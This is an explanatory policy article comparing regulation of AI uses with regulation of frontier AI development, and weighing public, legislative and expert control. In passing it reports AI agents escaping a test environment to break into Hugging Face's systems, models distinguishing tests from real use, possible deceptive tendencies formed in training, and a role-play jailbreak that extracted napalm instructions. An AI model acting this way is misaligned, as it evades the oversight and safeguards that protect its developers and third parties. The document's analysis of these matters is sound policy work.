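# Regulating AI's uses, regulating its development, and giving the public a say: where AI safety advocates stand

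## Two separate questions: what to regulate and who decides

AI regulation is the set of laws, standards and official decisions that govern how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. The sharpest disputes concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), only five to ten companies in the United States can build one, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

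People who want AI made safe disagree about what the law should regulate. Some favour use regulation, which sets rules on what people may use AI for and under what conditions, whichever model they choose. Others favour development regulation, which sets rules on how companies train, test and secure AI systems, or on whether they may build them. These rules apply before anyone outside the company uses the result. A second disagreement is about who should decide: companies, expert regulators, elected legislatures or citizens themselves. Public debate often merges the two disagreements, so "democratic oversight" and "regulating the technology" look like competing proposals.

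### The life of a model

A rule can apply before a company starts training a frontier model. A training run lasts months, takes up a large share of the company's chips, and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its output. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes requirements that could tighten over time. At first, companies would only notify the government of a planned run. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval, as for rocket launches. Nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, so such proposals usually rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies.

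During training, the law can require protection against theft and checks on data centres. Belfield suggests that auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Training also matters because, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, would form at this stage, and the people who later use the model would have little ability to detect them. The stage has no clear end, since improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

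Next comes testing, when staff and sometimes outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities. Rules can set which tests a company must run, who runs them and what happens after a bad result. The same international report warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI research. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) blame this and similar breaches on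 developers neglecting ordinary security practice, and add that developers did not notice most of the incidents until long afterwards.

A company may then put the model to work inside its own walls, writing code or running experiments, months before release or with no release planned. This stage is easy for a law to miss. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared how American and European rules treat it:

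- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, tie their public transparency reports to the moment a company makes a model available to a third party. For internal use they require confidential quarterly summaries of risk. They also require a review of risk assessments before a company uses a model "extensively" inside, but neither law defines the word.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would prohibit non-compliant deployment only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A system that never left would escape that sanction, however capable it was.
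- The European Union's AI Act probably does cover internal use, since it applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use. Yet the detailed reports on a model's abilities fall due only when the company places the model on the market.

The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a rule for every stage. As *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, companies that sign the code may continue with development, release or use only if they themselves judge the systemic risks acceptable.

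Release is the most visible point and the one that regulators of other products know best. An authority could use what Belfield calls a release gate to hold a model back until independent tests showed it to be acceptably safe. A company may release a model by selling access to it while keeping it on its own machines, where the company can withdraw it. It may instead publish the weights, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter, and that the company cannot recall.

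Use regulation applies once outsiders have the model. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system materially affected a person's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. Other rules apply after something has gone wrong. RAISE gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and SB 53 gives 15 days, but both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

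### One danger, five kinds of rule

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and break in. The law could respond at several points, each addressing a different part of the problem.

The most familiar response is to punish the attacker. Breaking into computers is already a crime in most countries, with or without AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the same is true of identity fraud. Such a law places no restrictions on the model or its maker. It works less well when there is no human attacker to punish, as at Hugging Face. Martin (2026) complains in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* that people conflate two questions: what malicious hackers will be able to do with the new capabilities, and who is legally accountable for what AI agents do. Existing law may partly answer the second. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global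 regulatory response* that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and that Alabama and California followed with subpoenas. These actions are investigations that began after the damage had occurred.

A second approach is to regulate the companies that run models and sell access to them, since criminals usually use a model through such a company. The law could require these companies to check who their customers are, watch for signs of an attack and close the accounts involved. OpenAI has asked governments to put security duties on the firms that host models and those that build applications on them, as well as on developers and users. Such duties would not stop a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

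A rule that binds the developer applies earlier, before the model is released. The company would have to test whether its model can find and exploit software flaws, train it to refuse such requests, protect the weights from theft and keep its test systems properly isolated. The duty to isolate test systems would also have covered the Hugging Face breach, which involved no customer. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company as a whole, because some failures, such as hiring a saboteur, have nothing to do with the properties of any one model.

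Pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth without halting it, gives the hospital time. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI can help defenders find and fix weaknesses before strong hacking tools become widely available. If capabilities grow more slowly, the window stays open longer, but the delay protects the hospital only if it installs the fixes in that time. Elsewhere OpenAI has called for shared safety bars that would determine when development should slow or stop.

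Finally, a government could ban the system itself. It might outlaw models with hacking abilities above some level, or outlaw only superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks), as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. Banning only superintelligence would do little to protect the hospital, since a weaker, legal model may be able to break into it. Supporters of such a ban mostly worry about other dangers, above all that humans could lose control of the system. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, takes a position short of a ban, arguing both for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

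A legislature can adopt several of these rules together. It mostly has to choose where to put the main effort, although banning a system makes rules for its safe use pointless.

### What a public say can mean

None of this settles who should choose the rule. The usual answer is "democracy", but people in the AI field use the word for quite different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes four meanings. Democratising use means letting more people use AI, democratising development means letting more people help build it, and democratising profits means spreading the money it earns. Only democratising governance concerns who makes the decisions. These goals can conflict. Publishing a model's weights widens access for everyone, including the hospital's attacker, and a public with real control over the decision might well vote against releasing them.

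Technical researchers mostly use "democratisation" to mean access. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined machine-learning papers with an explicit theme of democratisation and found that 75% never stated its goal. Authors who did mostly meant wider access and use, particularly by people without expertise. A company can therefore claim to have democratised AI while still making every decision about it.

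The public can also have more or less control over decisions. The weakest form is consultation, in which an authority asks people for their views and then does as it sees fit. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and a partner organisation gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a test model on them. But Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the new "constitution" the company published for its model Claude in January 2026 was written by a small internal team, with help from some outside experts and the model itself.

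Electing the representatives who legislate gives the public an indirect but enforceable say. *A democratic vision for AI governance and safety*, a policy brief from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, describes how members of parliament can require licences for companies that build frontier systems, summon executives to testify, and check that regulators have enough money. Voters can remove these members, but they are also voting on issues like taxes and schools, so they may never get to express a view on AI alone.

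Legislatures can delegate to an expert agency, which has the technical staff and can act faster. The public's influence then passes through both the legislature and the agency. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) applies the word "democratic" to an arrangement of this type, a federal framework with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as its main institution for frontier safety. The arrangement is democratic in the sense that its authority comes from elected officials, but it does not require anyone to ask the public about a particular decision.

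A citizens' assembly puts the question to the public more directly. Organisers choose members by lot to mirror the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The assembly's power depends on what happens to those recommendations. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) offer a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. At level 0 an authority decides alone, and at level 1 a public process informs its decision. At level 2 the process produces finished rules that take effect unless the authority uses a set procedure to amend or veto them. From level 3 the result is binding. At level 4 a binding process starts automatically when an agreed condition is met, such as a company wanting to release a new model, and at level 5 the public process also controls when and how such processes run. An organisation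 can be at different levels for different decisions.

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that assemblies decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, and later judge whether institutions kept to those decisions. Working out how an intruder got into a computer system suits an assembly less well, because it needs specialists and speed and may involve information too dangerous to share widely. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits on official action in advance. In the hospital case, citizens might decide how much hacking risk is acceptable in exchange for open-weight models, and leave the investigation of the break-in to engineers.

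### Why the two questions are independent

Any of these decision-makers could choose any of the rules. The Texas bill and the California law in the grid are real, and the other entries are hypothetical examples.

| Who decides | Rules on uses only | Rules on developers | Ban on the most powerful systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | A provider's terms of service forbid hacking | A developer follows its own safety policy | Developers agree among themselves not to build them |
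| Expert agency | A medical regulator approves diagnostic software product by product | A safety agency tests models before release | A licensing agency refuses every application |
| Legislature | Texas's HB 1709, had it passed | California's SB 53 | A parliament outlaws superintelligence |
| Citizens' assembly | Members hear the evidence and ask only for labels on AI-made content | Members set the tests that a model must pass | Members vote that nobody may build them |

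An agency of unelected experts could thus impose the strictest rule, and an assembly chosen by lottery could choose the lightest. In practice these ways of deciding overlap, because an agency normally has only the powers a legislature gave it, and an assembly's verdict binds nobody until some authority commits to following it.

Many advocates, then, see no need to choose between democratic oversight and regulation of the technology. WFD wants both binding laws on AI development and strong democratic checks, and its brief recommends licences for frontier companies and experiments with citizens' assemblies. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to a few executives and officials making high-stakes decisions without political accountability, and asks for representative, transparent and accountable governance. Austin's demands concern who decides, and they are compatible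 with either strict or mild rules.

Other advocates have to choose between getting the policy they want and letting the public decide, because the public might disagree with them. Someone who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone has reason to want a ban from whoever can deliver one, and would regard an assembly's vote to go ahead as a disaster, while someone who cares most about self-government would have to accept that vote. Lack of time can also force the choice. An advocate who thinks the danger is a year away may prefer to spend that year getting a law passed rather than organizing public deliberation. Landemore would prefer several years of deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly, but doubts that the world has that long and so proposes starting with a quick online consultation run through the AI companies' own products.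 In a later article, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore goes further and proposes that an assembly independent of both companies and governments should slow AI development.

Companies have their own reason to treat public processes and regulation as alternatives. Ovadya and colleagues, who support public processes, tell corporations that using them for certain critical decisions costs substantially less than reacting to regulation later. A company that followed this advice at level 1 of their scale would consult the public but keep the final decision, and it might also weaken the case for a law that would bind it.

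## The case for regulating uses and leaving development free

Some people who want AI made safe would let companies train whatever models they like and regulate only how people use them. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, made a similar argument in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023).

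### Why a model resembles a motor

A model takes in numbers and calculates other numbers from them. It affects nobody until someone connects it to a system that can act, such as a hospital's diagnostic software, so Howard infers that training a model cannot in itself do harm. A developer also cannot guarantee that a general-purpose model will stay harmless after training, just as a computer maker cannot guarantee that no customer will type a blackmail threat. A developer required to give such a guarantee would have to keep the full model to itself and sell access through a narrow, tightly controlled service. Howard thinks that would leave a dangerous amount of power with a handful of companies.

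Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or an electric car. Lawmakers can list the benefits and risks of blenders and cars, but they would struggle to write useful rules for motors in general. He also uses the comparison to argue against compute thresholds. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, he concedes, but either could run a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons lab. Similarly, small and large models can both give bad medical advice or generate disinformation. Ng would regulate applications according to what is at stake and how many people they reach, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter requirements than a research project tested on 100.

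Some human rights researchers also argue that AI's harm depends on the context in which people use it. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to treating risk as an objective property of models, both for this reason and because people choose which risks to name and measure. They want more attention to rights, accountability and remedy for people AI already affects, an aim compatible with regulating developers too.

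The motor comparison works well for harms that any competent model could cause, but less well for abilities that only the largest models have, because there more computation tends to mean more danger. Howard also assumes a clear gap between building a model and using it, which is harder to defend after agents broke into Hugging Face during a developer's own test.

Howard means his argument to hold even if AI turns out to be extremely dangerous. He reasons that rules on development would be merely unnecessary if progress stalls, but would leave too few people in control of AI if it becomes the most powerful technology in history. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Progress since 2023 has made that forecast hard to rely on.

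Ng's case depends more on the danger being small. In his Senate statement he estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century by multiplying three steps:

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000).
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice it or stop it (less than 1 in 100).
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100).

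The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng offered the calculation as an illustration of method and called his assumptions debatable. The second is probably the most debatable. Multiplying is valid only if each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Companies train their leading systems in similar ways, so a flaw that turned one system against people could well be present in the others. If the chance that the other systems fail to stop it were 1 in 2, the result would be 1 in 200,000, and that still covers only one route to disaster. Ng has not changed his view. In September 2026 he called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

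### What would take the place of rules on development

Howard would still regulate how AI is used. He supported the strict rules for high-risk applications that the EU was then drafting, because they deal with real harms and can make those most responsible directly liable. He would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks and audits before some kinds of connection. He would also secure the points where harm could become physical. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but in his view a smaller and less invasive one than restricting the world's computers.

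Many applications already have a regulator. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, relies on this point in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* to endorse a White House proposal that Congress use existing agencies with expertise in their fields and create no new AI regulator. An agency that approves medical devices knows how they fail and how a failure affects a patient. A general AI regulator would have to acquire comparable knowledge of medicine, lending and cars. Where existing law has a gap, a legislature can fill it with a narrow law. Writing in TIME in 2024, Ng praised the US Senate for unanimously passing the Defiance Act, a bill against nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and the Federal Trade Commission for acting against fake AI-written product reviews.

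Britain has tried this approach. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how successive governments settled on it, up to a 2022 policy paper which held that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Ministers asked existing regulators to apply common principles with a light touch, preferring guidance to new duties. They also admitted that regulators in different sectors might take inconsistent or contradictory approaches, and that businesses might face unnecessary burdens where regulators' responsibilities overlapped.

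The last argument for leaving development free is that regulating it could hold back harmless research. Ng attacked SB 1047 in TIME. The California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, would have made AI developers liable for certain harms. Ng argued that developers found its requirements ambiguous and would need many lawyers to comply, and that makers of free, open software could least afford them. Academics use open models to study how advanced systems go wrong, so fewer open models would also mean less safety research.

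A development rule with a higher threshold burdens less harmless work. Amendments to SB 1047 exempted developers from some requirements if their work cost less than $10 million or $100 million, depending on the type of work, and Ng accepted that such revisions had made the bill "less bad". Few university projects would cost that much. His objection about open models still applies, though, because the capable open models that academics study often come from companies large enough to be covered.

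### Who wants safety and who wants lighter rules

Howard argues that regulating AI's uses is safer than regulating its development. He expects open models to let far more people find and counter threats, as open-source software has done in computer security. He also accepts binding checks before people use AI for some dangerous purposes. Privacy International, a campaign group, also focuses on uses and wants stricter law. *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* describes AI as a highly adaptable technology "deployed in specific circumstances" and complains that Britain has gone nearly a decade without a robust, legally binding instrument.

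The R Street Institute mainly wants lighter rules. It praises the White House proposal for its "light-touch" framework and for offering an advantage over China, but says little about which uses the law should restrict. In January 2026 it published a *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, which asked Congress to override some state AI laws for a limited period. Such preemption could remove a state's rules on uses as easily as its rules on developers.

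Ng is somewhere between them. He wants mandatory transparency for the largest platforms, with access for academics and journalists, and more public money for agencies that estimate AI risks. He also argues that SB 1047 would have made AI less safe. But much of his case is about innovation and competition, and he runs an investment fund for AI companies. He in turn accuses large companies of stoking fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Either side may have an interest in its conclusion, but that does not affect whether its arguments are sound.

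### How the EU AI Act regulates uses

The European Union has written the most detailed rules of this type. Its AI Act sorts uses by risk and sets different duties for each level.

Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited some uses of AI, including harmful subliminal manipulation, social scoring, and software that infers people's emotions at work or at school, except for medical or safety reasons. In 2026 lawmakers added apps that "nudify" pictures of people. This ban took effect in December and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. These prohibitions fit the theory of use regulation well because the forbidden purpose is easy to name and the rule is the same whichever model the app runs on.

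The Act allows high-risk uses under conditions. It lists areas in which a bad decision can seriously affect someone's life, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, and also covers AI used as a safety part in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A firm that builds software on top of a general-purpose model to rank job applicants must, before selling it, set up a risk-management process, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, make the software keep logs, design it so that a person can oversee it, and assess whether it complies. The employer who buys it must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to supervise it, keep the logs and tell workers about it. Public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders that score people's credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. Software in a listed area can be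 exempt from the high-risk duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile people.

Below these levels, the Act mostly requires disclosure, such as telling users that a chatbot is a machine. Most other uses carry no special duties, and the Act largely doesn't cover research and testing before a system goes on the market.

The EU has not yet applied the high-risk duties, which are the main part of its use regulation, so there are no results to cite for or against them. The duties were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed areas and a year later for products. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed areas and August 2, 2028 for products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

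The Act has a separate chapter that places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those duties already apply, so Europe began regulating frontier developers before it began enforcing most of its conditions on high-risk uses. Constantin notes that one paragraph of the Act's preamble lists both the risks that Ng wants governments to prioritise and the loss of control that Ng calls science fiction. Howard, who welcomed the rules on applications and disclosure in 2023, had opposed the European Parliament's plans to regulate the models themselves.

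### The burden on everyone who uses AI

Dean Ball, whose work with Ramakrishnan favours regulating frontier companies as whole entities, accepts that the law should punish people who commit fraud or other crimes with AI, but he objects to rules that apply before any harm has happened. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he points out that many use rules are of this sort, including Colorado's SB 205 and the AI Act's assessments of fundamental rights. Businesses that deploy AI already face liability, and these rules also require them to write risk assessments. Ball thinks the extra paperwork doesn't settle what a responsible deployment looks like in a given field, and would rather have regulators set measurable standards.

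Rules on frontier developers would bind only a handful of companies, while a preventive rule on uses can bind every employer that screens applicants with AI and every bank that scores loans with it, including small firms that had no part in building the model. This turns one of the main arguments for regulating uses into an argument against it.

Supporters of use regulation have a partial answer. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to listed areas, and Ng's scheme would spare products that reach few people. Ball also doesn't address a weakness of liability after the fact, which is that people can sue only if they know an AI system affected them, and often they don't. Later enforcement therefore requires some disclosure first, though disclosure costs a business much less than a full assessment. Ball accepts that some areas merit advance assessment by deployers, but objects to relying on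 it too heavily.

Europe's experience supports him on standards. The EU wrote its high-risk duties before the technical standards for meeting them were ready, and this was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing in late 2025 to postpone those duties.

### Liability that stops at the deployer

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, makes a more basic objection. It concludes that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. A deployer is often the weaker party and less able to spot or prevent a risk. For example, if a local council buys a tool for flagging benefit fraud and the tool wrongly singles out one ethnic group, the council has to answer to the people affected, though it may have no way to examine the underlying model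 and no bargaining power to change the contract.

In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee traces the problem to when the law applies, because British laws that could cover AI do so mainly at deployment. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one that poses unacceptable risks, and developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute only if they choose to. The committee also found the existing rules fragmented and hard to navigate, with no single body to coordinate them. Ministers had admitted a similar weakness when they chose to rely on sector regulators.

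The government answers that existing law already reaches developers. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the committee in evidence published by the UK Parliament that data protection and equality law apply to AI as they do to older statistical methods. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, partly agrees. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that contract, negligence, product liability and other established doctrines can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime. But the taskforce also found, as Legal IT Insider noted in *AI liability clarified?*, that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee. The developer of a model with thousands of uses can claim that many harms were unforeseeable. Victims may well have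 someone to sue, as the taskforce says, but the committee objects that it will often be the deployer rather than the developer.

Better use rules could fix some of these problems. The AI Act puts many of its high-risk duties on the firm that builds an application, and requires suppliers of components to give that firm the information it needs to comply. Howard's own principle, that the law should hold the most responsible party directly liable, would sometimes make the model's developer liable. But these measures still depend on someone identifying a risky use. Ball gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under use rules alone, the police would have to pursue each fraud, while the developer would have little or no duty to make the model harder to abuse. Ball would use private certification to give developers that responsibility, whereas the committee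 wants a statute and a public regulator, so the objection comes from more than one political camp.

The committee asked for duties, varying by role, on everyone who designs, develops or deploys high-risk systems, and for official approval before anyone provides or deploys the riskiest ones. It started from human rights, but one of the prohibitions it recommended would cover developing or providing very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International says the deadline passed without any commitments.

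## The case for binding the companies that build frontier models

A hospital that rents a frontier model can filter the model's answers and supervise the staff who use it, but it can't change how the model was trained, and it has little chance of finding a hidden dangerous ability or stopping a thief from copying the weights. Only the developer can do these things well, so many people who work on AI safety want the law to bind developers first.

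The standard version of their argument appeared in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that Howard was answering. Markus Anderljung wrote it with many co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. In a shorter article with the same title, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) explain why rules on use may come too late.

Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers had used OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it reasoned when told to think step by step. A dangerous ability could stay hidden in the same way, so Anderljung and Korinek want intensive testing before and after release. Safeguards also fail, as in April 2023, when a user got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Anderljung and Korinek conclude that a developer can't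 simply add safety at the end, and may have to build some models without certain abilities, for example by removing material from the training data.

Their last reason is that abilities spread. Roughly two years after GPT-3 appeared, there was an open model about as capable, and one research team removed the safety filters from an open model made by Meta for less than $200. Once a dangerous model has spread, rules on its use are hard to enforce.

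Rules on use are still necessary. Anderljung and Korinek compare AI to aviation, where the regulator approves each new type of aircraft but also sets rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers. They also admit that a developer often can't see the context that separates a harmful use from a harmless one. A developer could test a model thoroughly and still not know that a bank's loan software built on it treats one group of applicants unfairly.

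### How weak rules on deployers can backfire

Economic theory offers another reason for binding developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a game between a developer, which builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a market such as medical screening.

The developer moves first and chooses a level of safety. The specialist can then raise that level but not lower it. Each firm pays for the safety it adds, and the cost grows with the square of the amount. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the firms split the revenue in a proportion they agreed beforehand. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's version, for the finished product, or for both, and nobody cheats. If the developer brings safety to *a* and the specialist brings it to *b*, their profits are:

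- Developer: (developer's share × *r* × *b*) − *c*₀*a*²
- Specialist: (specialist's share × *r* × *b*) − *c*₁(*b* − *a*)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the two firms' costs. Suppose that all three equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

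Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the market would have produced. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 to sell anything. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is less safe than with no rule. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such minimum exists in every version of this simple game in which both firms receive a share of the revenue.

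Binding both firms can have the opposite effect. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. The firms couldn't have achieved this by promise alone, because once the developer had spent its money, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it had agreed. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

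The game is not an argument against strict rules on use. Its theorem applies only to weak rules, because a minimum at or above the level the market would reach by itself cannot backfire. The game also assumes that customers pay for safety and that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer neglects. Neither assumption fits the dangers that most worry Anderljung and Korinek. A specialist may be unable to remove a tendency to deceive that formed during training, and an AI model that escapes from a laboratory harms people who never bought it. The game therefore adds little to the case for binding developers against those dangers, which rests on what only a developer can do.

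### From the white paper to the statute book

Anderljung and Korinek describe three building blocks for regulation. The first is a set of safety standards for development and release, written with experts from industry, universities and civil society and revised often. The second is a way for regulators to see what companies are doing, through disclosure, monitoring, model registration and whistleblower protection. The third is an authority that makes the standards binding, punishes breaches and possibly licenses the release, or even the development, of frontier models. For the riskiest systems, the burden would be on the company to show that its model was safe enough.

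In the United States, the first step was an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their security measures and safety test results. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that the government had no clear power to stop a dangerous release it learned about this way. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

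California had meanwhile tried to go further with SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), with Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer as lead writers. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish how they manage risks, and whistleblowers, outside evaluators and a system for reporting accidents would make it possible to check what they publish. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, largely follows this advice.

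*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the report, requiring companies by law to produce evidence helps with both problems. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

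The approach also leaves much of the rule-making to the companies, and some of the people behind it have joined them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, is now at OpenAI.

Visibility has advanced furthest of the three building blocks. Standards are mainly documents that companies write for themselves, although the EU adds its Code of Practice. Compliance is enforced with fines for broken promises, missing reports and false statements. Neither the American laws nor the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

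### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and manage internal use of their models. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. The law bans retaliation against employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

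According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the original provisions with a text very close to California's SB 53, but without that law's protections for whistleblowers. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and it bars large developers from building or running frontier models in New York without first filing a statement of who owns the company. That amounts to compulsory registration, though the office can't refuse a developer on safety grounds.

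The EU's duties apply more widely. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (general-purpose models) |
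|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 under the original timetable |
| Main targets | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Made public | Safety framework; risk summary for each new model | The same | Summary of training data |
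| Sent to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus the ownership statement | Technical documentation and risk information |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

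Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's transparency reports are published online, where journalists and rival researchers can check them, while the EU mostly sends disclosures to regulators. A regulator can see secrets that a company would never publish, but outsiders then have to trust the regulator to act on them.

The fines differ far more. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $300 million, whereas California's would stay at $1 million per violation. In both American states, these fines apply only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report critical incidents, but the laws set no such fine for failing to do so.

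The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the incident fell below the threshold for compulsory reporting. The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only when it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

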